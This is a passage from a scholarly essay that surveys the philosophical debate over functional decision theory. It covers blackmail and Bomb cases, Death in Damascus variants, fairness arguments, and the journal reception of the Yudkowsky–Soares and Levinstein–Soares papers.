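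In Schwarz's example, a blackmailer demands $1 and threatens ruin if the victim refuses. Schwarz says that of course one should pay. If ruin means losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent would also pay, unless the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.9% of the time, refusing would cost $1,000 on average, so the agent pays the dollar. A human blackmailer is unlikely to be accurate enough for the agent to refuse. But Schwarz stipulates only that his blackmailer is extremely reliable, which allows an error rate of one in ten million. In that case, FDT does recommend refusing to pay the dollar and accepting ruin.

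He objects that her reason for refusing concerns something she can no longer choose: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also stipulates that she will never be in such a situation again, so refusing cannot build a reputation. Finally, he points out the formal oddity that the value FDT assigns to refusing comes mainly from situations in which nobody has threatened her and she has nothing to refuse.

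The LessWrong user dxu replied that the story never establishes that the person holding the letter is real. She might, dxu argued, be the hypothetical victim whose response the blackmailer is predicting, and if she refuses, she is very probably hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He could see what dxu probably meant, but saw no argument that this matters for rational choice. He had already granted that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

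### Bomb

MacAskill designed his Bomb case to make this kind of advice look as bad as possible. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if it predicted that she would take Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion times. It left a note explaining that it had predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her actions again.

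Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take Left, because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would almost certainly be no bomb. As in mechanical blackmail, the calculation compares the $100 cost of taking Right with the expected loss from taking Left, which is one trillion-trillionth of the value she places on her life. Under FDT she should therefore take Left unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

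MacAskill argues that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. It says that an agent who is certain which state the world is in and what each act would yield should take the act that yields most. He thinks such a case requires no theory of expected utility, so any plausible theory must respect the principle. To the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, he replies that a version for near-certainty would work as well. The principle also rules out leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem and, if the hitchhiker cares only about money, paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem. Anyone who thinks it rational to pay the driver for selfish reasons therefore rejects the principle.

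Demski replies that a decision problem must include how agents come to be in it, and that a choice should be judged by the resulting probabilities. By MacAskill's own description, someone who takes Left is overwhelmingly likely never to meet a bomb. Demski writes that complaining about the exception is like losing a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in one's favour and concluding that it was a bad bet. If the problem were only "a bomb or a $100 fee", with no predictor behind it, FDT would recommend paying the fee. Unlike CDT and EDT, FDT treats this problem as different from MacAskill's.

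The comparison is imperfect, because a gambler who has lost can do nothing about it, while the agent facing the bomb can still pay $100 to avoid it. MacAskill also doubts the standard itself. He says that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since learned that she prefers hummus should choose hummus, whatever her earlier probabilities favoured. Demski answers that those probabilities are used to evaluate whole policies, and that "take whichever you turn out to like" is a better policy than "take avocado regardless". This answers the sandwich example, but in Bomb the best policy still differs from the best act given what the agent now knows.

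### What did the predictor predict?

Others who replied to MacAskill question whether Bomb, as he wrote it, supports his conclusion. A commenter under his essay observed that he does not say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb. If she saw none, she would have taken Left, and the real agent's policy can be "Left if there is no bomb, Right if there is". On finding a bomb, the real agent knows that the predictor has erred, and she takes Right and pays the $100. The commenter thinks UDT recommends this too.

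If the simulation did see a bomb, she cannot tell whether she is the simulation. The commenter thought that a selfish person should then take Right, since Left would kill her if she is real, and she would lose nothing by either choice if she is a simulation. UDT cannot give this answer, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter considered this a problem for applying UDT to humans but not to AIs, since nobody needs to give an AI such selfish values. Someone else objected that even a selfish person would commit to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that she had not done so.

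*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a post of August 2025, uses the simulation to defend FDT. It argues that the agent cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulated one, so she does not take Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn, as MacAskill puts it. She has to choose for both, and Left is harmless for the simulation. Commenters objected that a predictor might examine her brain without simulating her. She would then have no reason to think she is a simulation, though FDT's calculation would be the same. They also pointed out that an agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever the note predicts. The predictor would then be wrong whenever its note truthfully reported its prediction, so a predictor that almost never errs cannot always leave a truthful note.

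*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (Schmied 2026) offers the most careful repair of MacAskill's case. It removes the note and any mention of a simulation. The boxes are transparent, and the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Right holds a glitter bomb that would take her hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left if she would rather run a risk of one in a trillion trillion than clean. MacAskill's case therefore survives the objections to its wording.

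*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts the verdict and compares it to a more familiar case. An extortionist can encrypt a company's files and demand $100, but loses money on any company that refuses, so it attacks only those it expects to pay. Companies that refuse do better as a group, though very occasionally one of them loses its files. Bomb has the same structure, with the bomb in place of the encryption. The post summarizes the dispute as "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and its author doubts that the word "rational" settles who is right.

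### Do FDT agents get more utility?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for judging the policy on the grounds that FDT agents get more of what they want, and they say this argument gives their others force. *Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the same claim about problems with accurate predictors. Schwarz replies that whether FDT agents do better depends on when one starts counting. Among agents who have already received a blackmail letter, those who follow CDT do far better. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the letters they never received.

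Since a predictor could reward any rule, however foolish, Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. They know of no fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory, but they admit that they cannot define fairness formally. In their example, someone punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of a certain FDT agent. That agent always loses, and a CDT agent may not, although the punishment depends only on what each of them does. Intuitively, the equivalent problem for the CDT agent would punish him for doing the same thing as a copy of himself, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no general way to translate a problem from one theory to another.

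Bentham's Bulldog argues against FDT using unfair cases, such as a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. This is a weak objection. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, written in reply, points out that for every problem that rewards only followers of CDT, there is another that rewards only followers of FDT, so such cases cannot favour either theory.

Schwarz makes a more basic criticism of fairness by asking what it means for an outcome to "depend" on behaviour. If it means that the behaviour is evidence for the outcome, EDT will often do best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the payout also depends on what is already in the box. FDT does best when dependence is defined as it is in FDT. MacAskill likewise thinks that the argument begs the question, since each theory maximises expected utility under its own definition.

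Demski denies that the positions are symmetrical. If a CDT or EDT agent could choose the procedure she will use in later problems, she would often choose FDT by her own theory's standard, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent would not want to switch to CDT for that one decision even with the blackmail letter in her hand. This is a better argument than the appeal to fair problems because it relies on each theory's own standard. But a causal theorist can again reply that the best disposition to have need not produce the best act.

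Schwarz also describes a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse. A man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make his life miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If he follows FDT too, he therefore has children and is miserable.

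A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied that the father must have had a father in the same position, and so on back. If every ancestor chose by the same function, and existed only because the one before had children, the chain could never have begun. Schwarz answered that he meant the dependence to be probable, not certain, which removes the contradiction. He added that he could not see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case. A defender could look for one by counting the descendants who would otherwise never have lived, but this requires treating non-existence as a loss to someone. The defender also can't easily call the case unfair on the grounds that the father's choice affects the outcome, because the outcome of the twin prisoner's dilemma also depends on another person's choice, and FDT's defenders count that case as a success.

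### Judging acts or designing agents

MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are answering a different question from everyone else. He distinguishes a standard of success from a procedure for meeting it. In chess the standard is checkmate, but a player who thinks about nothing else will lose to one who follows rules of thumb. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts. When Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory one would want a beloved daughter to follow, they are asking about procedures, and the answer depends on the world she lives in. The answer probably won't be CDT, EDT or FDT, since no human brain could carry out their calculations from moment to moment. He thinks the same holds for what to program into an AI, where the answer also depends on the system's computing resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems make FDT more useful, because programs are easier to copy and predict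 than people are.

His alternative is "global" CDT, which applies CDT's standard to acts, characters, rules, dispositions and anything else one might evaluate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, if others can tell what sort of person she is. He would treat blackmail and the hitchhiker the same way.

Schwarz would keep CDT and change what the agent wants. If the players in the twin prisoner's dilemma care about each other's money as much as their own, cooperation is the dominant act, because it yields a total of $2,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 when the twin cooperates, and $1,001,000 instead of $2,000 when the twin defects. A vengeful victim who would rather ruin her blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay and will seldom receive threats. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem,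 but Schwarz says that such situations almost never arise. His proposal explains why evolution might have favoured pride and sympathy. It is less help to an agent who cares only about her own money, and he concedes that in a world like ours purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes with FDT.

Demski thinks that global CDT gives FDT's defenders most of what they want. It can evaluate, among other things, an algorithm's output for a given input, and for the input "bomb in Left" the best output is "Left". He wants the evaluations of procedures, policies and acts to agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy takes the best act.

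Schmied uses counterfactual mugging to raise a different problem for global CDT. A predictor tosses a coin and, on tails, asks the agent for $100. On heads, it would have given her $10,000 if it had predicted that she would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Suppose that the outcome of the toss was physically determined in advance and that she had formed no disposition for such a case before learning of it. Once she knows that the coin fell tails, the world where it fell heads no longer counts in evaluating anything, including dispositions, so global CDT gives her no reason to pay.

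Schmied proposes to keep FDT's advice and give up its claim to be a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it pays to commit oneself in advance against blackmail. One could therefore make a single general commitment, now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed oneself to. In front of the bomb, an agent who has done this takes Left out of loyalty to her past self, and she can admit that the act is irrational. (Schmied offers this as a way of persuading sceptics, and personally thinks that FDT's defenders are closer to the truth.)

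Commenting on Schmied's post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran held that CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about algorithms. He took Newcomb problems to show that the rational algorithm does not always produce the rational act. Yudkowsky rejected this division, replying that FDT compares the possible outputs of one fixed algorithm, not different algorithms. On his account, FDT does tell the agent in front of the bomb what to do, and it contradicts CDT.

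He also denied that a CDT agent who makes the general commitment becomes an FDT agent. She commits herself because of what the commitment will cause, so she has no reason to change how she responds to forecasts that predictors have already made. Schmied thinks this makes no practical difference to humans, since nobody has yet predicted them in enough detail. Wei Dai thought it made no sense to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational when nobody had yet ruled out a theory on which they should always do what is rational.

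## The Death in Damascus paper, the journal rejection and philosophers' response

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, the defence of FDT that reached a philosophy journal, avoids most of these disputes. Levinstein and Soares rely mainly on problems in which Death has predicted where the agent will be, and she must choose where to go without knowing where he is. They accept that opinion on Newcomb's problem is too divided to settle anything, and expect more agreement about these cases.

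### Three appointments with Death

Death tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Yesterday Death, whose predictions are never wrong, predicted which city she would choose and committed to going there. If they are in the same city, she dies. Gibbard and Harper devised the original problem, and Levinstein and Soares added the $1.

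A CDT agent holds Death's location fixed when she compares her options, but her opinion about his location depends on what she expects herself to do. If s is her probability of staying, it is also her probability that Death will be in Damascus:

Stay: (1 − s) × $1,000

Flee: s × $1,000 − $1

If she is 90% confident that she will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899, so CDT recommends fleeing and she leans that way. But the more she leans towards fleeing, the more she expects Death to be in Aleppo, and once she is sure she will flee, CDT recommends staying.

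Joyce argued in 2012 that she should not act on her first calculation, because its result is new evidence about where Death is. She should revise her probabilities and recalculate until nothing changes. This happens at a 50.05% probability of staying and 49.95% of fleeing, when the two options are worth the same. Joyce then permits either. Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks that CDT determines only what she should believe at this point, not what she should do.

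At this equilibrium, a CDT agent values each option at $499.50, even though she knows she will die either way. Levinstein and Soares object that she may therefore pay $1 for a pointless journey. An FDT agent treats Death's prediction as depending on her decision function's output. She therefore values staying at $0 and fleeing at -$1, so she stays.

Random Coin adapts a case that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, published in 2014. Fleeing is now free, and a stranger offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. She can use the coin to choose her city. Death can foresee whether she will buy it but not how it will land, so she has a 50% chance of survival if she buys it and none if she doesn't. Levinstein and Soares assume that Death can also foresee the result of any coin she tosses in her head.

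Under CDT, the values of staying and fleeing always add up to $1,000, so at least one of them is worth $500 or more. The coin is worth the average of the two minus its $1 price, or $499, so she never buys it. Under FDT and EDT, staying and fleeing are each worth $0, so she should buy it.

Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend the coin, so they designed Death on Olympus to be a problem for every standard version. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death goes to a different place, she lives forever, which is worth $1,000 to her. If she dies on Olympus, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. After subtracting the price of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

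| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Both cities are better than the mountain in every column, so climbing is dominated. A CDT agent goes to one of the cities, meets Death and gets 0. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever her function sends her, so she compares only 0, 0 and 500, and climbs. An EDT agent also climbs, but for the wrong reason, according to Levinstein and Soares. Spohn's is the only causal theory they think might avoid the CDT agent's outcome, and it also one-boxes.

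The case is less neutral between one-boxers and two-boxers than they suggest. A climber can be sure that Death is on Olympus and that she would have been $500 better off in either city, much as a one-boxer can be sure she is leaving $1,000 behind. Anyone who takes both boxes to avoid leaving that money behind has the same reason not to climb. The case should persuade only two-boxers who find it absurd to choose a payoff they know will be zero.

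### Psychopath Button and Murder Lesion

In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but she is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. On Joyce's account, a CDT agent ends up nearly certain that she won't press, but there may still be a small probability that she does. An FDT agent never presses. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various circumstances, which depends on one's decision function. If her function returned "press", she would therefore be a psychopath, even though whether someone is a psychopath is fixed at birth.

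In a note, they mention another reading, in which psychopathy bypasses a person's reasoning and partly controls her actions directly. An FDT agent would then presumably press the button if she thought psychopaths were rare enough. So FDT's advice again depends on a graph that someone has to draw by hand.

In Murder Lesion, a problem from Joyce, an agent is aiming a gun at a despot and deciding whether to shoot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands tremble. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, compared with one in ten people without it. Shooters with the lesion always miss, and the others always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

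With a 20% chance of the lesion, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But as a CDT agent leans towards shooting, she thinks it more likely that she has the lesion. She settles on a probability of 25%, at which shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. Levinstein and Soares write that she will then shoot 25% of the time, however strongly shooting correlates with the lesion. That is true only if the correlation is perfect, and she then loses 7.5 on average. With Joyce's figures, she would shoot about 32% of the time and lose about 5.4 on average.

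Levinstein and Soares argue that FDT avoids this trouble because a lesion cannot change a mathematical function's output for given inputs, so it must affect the agent's act by some other route. In their version, the lesion affects which of two algorithms a person has. With probability y, the algorithm shoots or abstains automatically, whatever FDT advises. The advice matters only in the remaining cases, where the chance of the lesion is still 20%. "Shoot" is therefore worth 2 × (1 − y), and FDT recommends it.

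Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, and attribute this to cases where FDT does not control the choice. This is a reasonable defence, but a CDT agent can use it too. If her deliberation also matters only where the lesion has not taken over, she can estimate her chance of having it at 20% and choose to shoot. Levinstein and Soares criticise CDT for a loss that occurs in a version of the problem where the lesion does influence deliberate choices.

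### How causal theorists answer the coin

Schwarz replied to Ahmed's original case in *Dicing with death*, a blog post named after Ahmed's paper. If a CDT agent's deliberation ends in indecision, something other than deliberation has to break the tie, and to her the result will look random. Schwarz asks whether Death can predict that result, and whether he can predict the coin. With survival worth 10 and death worth 0, he gives these average payoffs:

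| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four cases, but this is partly because Schwarz does not count staying undecided as one of the EDT agent's options. Ahmed's argument depends on the case in the third row.

There Schwarz denies that CDT recommends indecision at all. An undecided agent is certain to meet Death, so she expects any definite choice to be better. But if she is sure that she will buy the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks slightly better still, since it saves the fee. Neither indecision nor any choice is stable. Schwarz calls this "a little awkward" but finds it plausible. Suppose the agent had to give up her arms to get the coin. If she were confident that she would do so, she would think she had a fair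 chance of surviving with her arms intact by going to Aleppo instead. Schwarz suggests that Ahmed's intuition may come from assuming that some option must be rational.

He leaves open whether CDT should give no verdict here or needs a further rule. Levinstein and Soares reject the first option because a general theory of choice should give an answer. For the second, Schwarz observes that states of mind can be ranked by how well an agent in them can expect to do, which would put buying the coin first. This brings him close to Ahmed's verdict. The same ranking would cause a problem on Olympus, where it would put the dominated climb first.

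Lu's *On Dicing with Death*, an undergraduate dissertation at the London School of Economics, defends CDT more directly. Lu argues that an agent who can randomise in her head, or toss the penny she was going to spend, has no reason to pay a merchant for a coin to toss. Lu asks how Death could foresee those results but not the result of the merchant's coin. Statistics on her past behaviour would not help Death, because she has never been in such a situation, and a simulation of her deliberation would stop at the equilibrium.

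The second point is weaker than it looks. The agent cannot predict how her own indecision will end, but someone else might be able to. If an ordinary physical process in her brain breaks the tie, Death could simulate that process as well.

Lu also argues that the case for buying the coin rests on a confusion, and compares two goalkeepers who each save 99% of penalties. The first predicts the kicker's shot from her movements as she shoots. She has a gadget that randomises the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar, and she should clearly use it. The second makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget against him would only leave her with a scar, and that people who would buy the coin are thinking of the first goalkeeper. But even against the second goalkeeper, kickers who used the gadget would score half the time, and the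 others 1% of the time. A reader who would buy the coin will probably use the gadget too. Lu grants that CDT agents would fare badly against Death but blames the situation, as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem.

### One paper published, one rejected

MIRI announced the first version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* in March 2017, and Soares and Levinstein presented it at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May. In November 2019 MIRI reported that the *Journal of Philosophy* had accepted a revised version, which came out in May 2020. The wording became more cautious in revision. The 2017 abstract says that EDT and CDT face "fatal" counterexamples, and the published version omits the word "fatal".

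Yudkowsky and Soares posted their longer paper in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018. It appears never to have come out in a journal. The known details of its rejection come from Schwarz, who refereed it for a philosophy journal he does not name and published his reasons in 2018. The paper had already been through one round of revisions. He recommended another, with major changes, but the editors rejected the paper because serious problems remained. The version he read may differ from the public one.

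Schwarz separated his reasons for disagreeing with FDT from his reasons for not recommending publication, because papers that deserve publication seldom convince him. He thought this one made a significant point. His main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares conflated supposing that the agent performs an act with supposing that the decision function outputs it. If they meant the act, their theory would be a special case of CDT as philosophers such as Joyce define it. But they can't have meant that, because FDT's reason for refusing blackmail rests mostly on cases in which there is no threat to refuse.

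He objected that they did not mention two close predecessors, Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and Justin Fisher's "disposition-based" decision theory. He called their criticisms of EDT and CDT "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". They wrote as if everyone agreed that both theories fail, when most causal theorists think CDT handles the supposed counterexamples correctly. They also discussed Pearl's comparatively sketchy version of CDT and ignored most of the detailed ones.

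Two of the mistakes Schwarz lists are about the rival theories. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that, according to EDT, an agent who is certain she will do something must do it. Schwarz guessed that they took the value of every other act to be undefined, because its probability is zero, and then treated any number as greater than an undefined one. Many philosophers reject the first step, and he saw no reason to accept the second. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that under CDT the agent must imagine her act changing while her decision function stays the same, which would be impossible. Schwarz replied that a causal theorist who imagines her taking one box also imagines her function returning "one-box".

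He also disputed their claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT, partly because of his worry about incoherent probabilities. The theorem also requires that the agent performs an act in the supposed situation used to evaluate it. FDT violates this condition in blackmail cases, because if the agent's function returned "refuse", she would probably receive no threat and so would not refuse anything.

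Schwarz thought that a few more rounds of major revisions could probably have made the paper publishable. He added that highly ranked journals accept under 5% of submissions, and that the editors' reason for rejecting it was not that its authors were outsiders. Some of FDT's supporters disagreed. In *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, a LessWrong discussion of his report, dxu wrote that academic philosophers were "nearly incapable" of noticing the assumption behind CDT. Another commenter thought it premature to blame philosophers' rigidity, because on dxu's account an agent may be unsure whether she exists at all, and Yudkowsky and Soares had neither stated nor defended a view on which that makes sense.

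The Damascus paper avoids several of the faults that Schwarz found. In the anonymised manuscript of the journal version, Levinstein and Soares discuss Joyce's and Arntzenius's accounts at length and cite Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier. They do not claim a representation theorem. They state that the agent should intervene on her algorithm rather than her act, but that FDT still tells her which act to perform, not which algorithm to have. They also admit that FDT will remain "underspecified in important respects" without a theory of impossible suppositions and an account of when two algorithms are similar.

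They were selective about cases as well. Neither the transparent Newcomb problem nor mechanical blackmail appears in the manuscript, even in the notes. The only blackmail problem is the termite letter, where both CDT and FDT imply that the agent should not pay. In a note, they write that their preferred version of FDT differs from CDT in "a few more important" ways that need not concern the reader. The journal's referees therefore did not have to judge the advice that Schwarz and MacAskill found hardest to accept, and the paper's acceptance is no evidence that philosophers now accept that advice.

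### FDT's standing among philosophers

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, written a few months before the acceptance, MacAskill reported that academic decision theorists did not take FDT seriously and had said little about it in public. In 2022, Schwarz gave a further reason, which he called anecdotal. He said that people usually defend the theory with "hubris".

Little peer-reviewed work uses FDT still. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) use it in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* to refine the case against EDT. They agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news, but deny that one-boxing in Newcomb's problem shows this. FDT also one-boxes, but its formula has the same form as CDT's, so causal theorists cannot accuse it of managing the news.

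Isaacs and Levinstein therefore offer a new case. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red for tails or green for heads, with 90% accuracy. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later flash red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, and he knows that he will decide the same way each time he sees red.

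John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, after a green light that he has forgotten, and the flash may be red only because he rigged it. His probability of torture is then somewhere between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore tells him to pay, though paying does nothing about the torture. CDT and FDT both tell him to keep his money. (Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that the probabilities depend on a disputed view about how to reason when one does not know what time it is.)

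This case supports FDT against EDT, and unlike the termite letter, it needs no outside predictor, since John only has to predict himself. But it gives no reason to prefer FDT to CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein do not endorse FDT. They write of its "merits or demerits" and expect causal theorists to object that it gives wrong verdicts and perhaps relies on bad metaphysics.

The blogger who restated the case against FDT in June 2026 at first counted Levinstein as a supporter, then corrected the post to say that he does not hold the theory. By the blogger's estimate, that left no academic decision theorist who does. A commenter objected that many accomplished philosophers now work at least partly in industry, including at AI companies, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT. The commenter gave no names or figures, and the blogger's estimate was also an impression. Counting one-boxers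 would not show how many philosophers accept FDT, because followers of EDT and of Spohn's and Meacham's theories also take one box.
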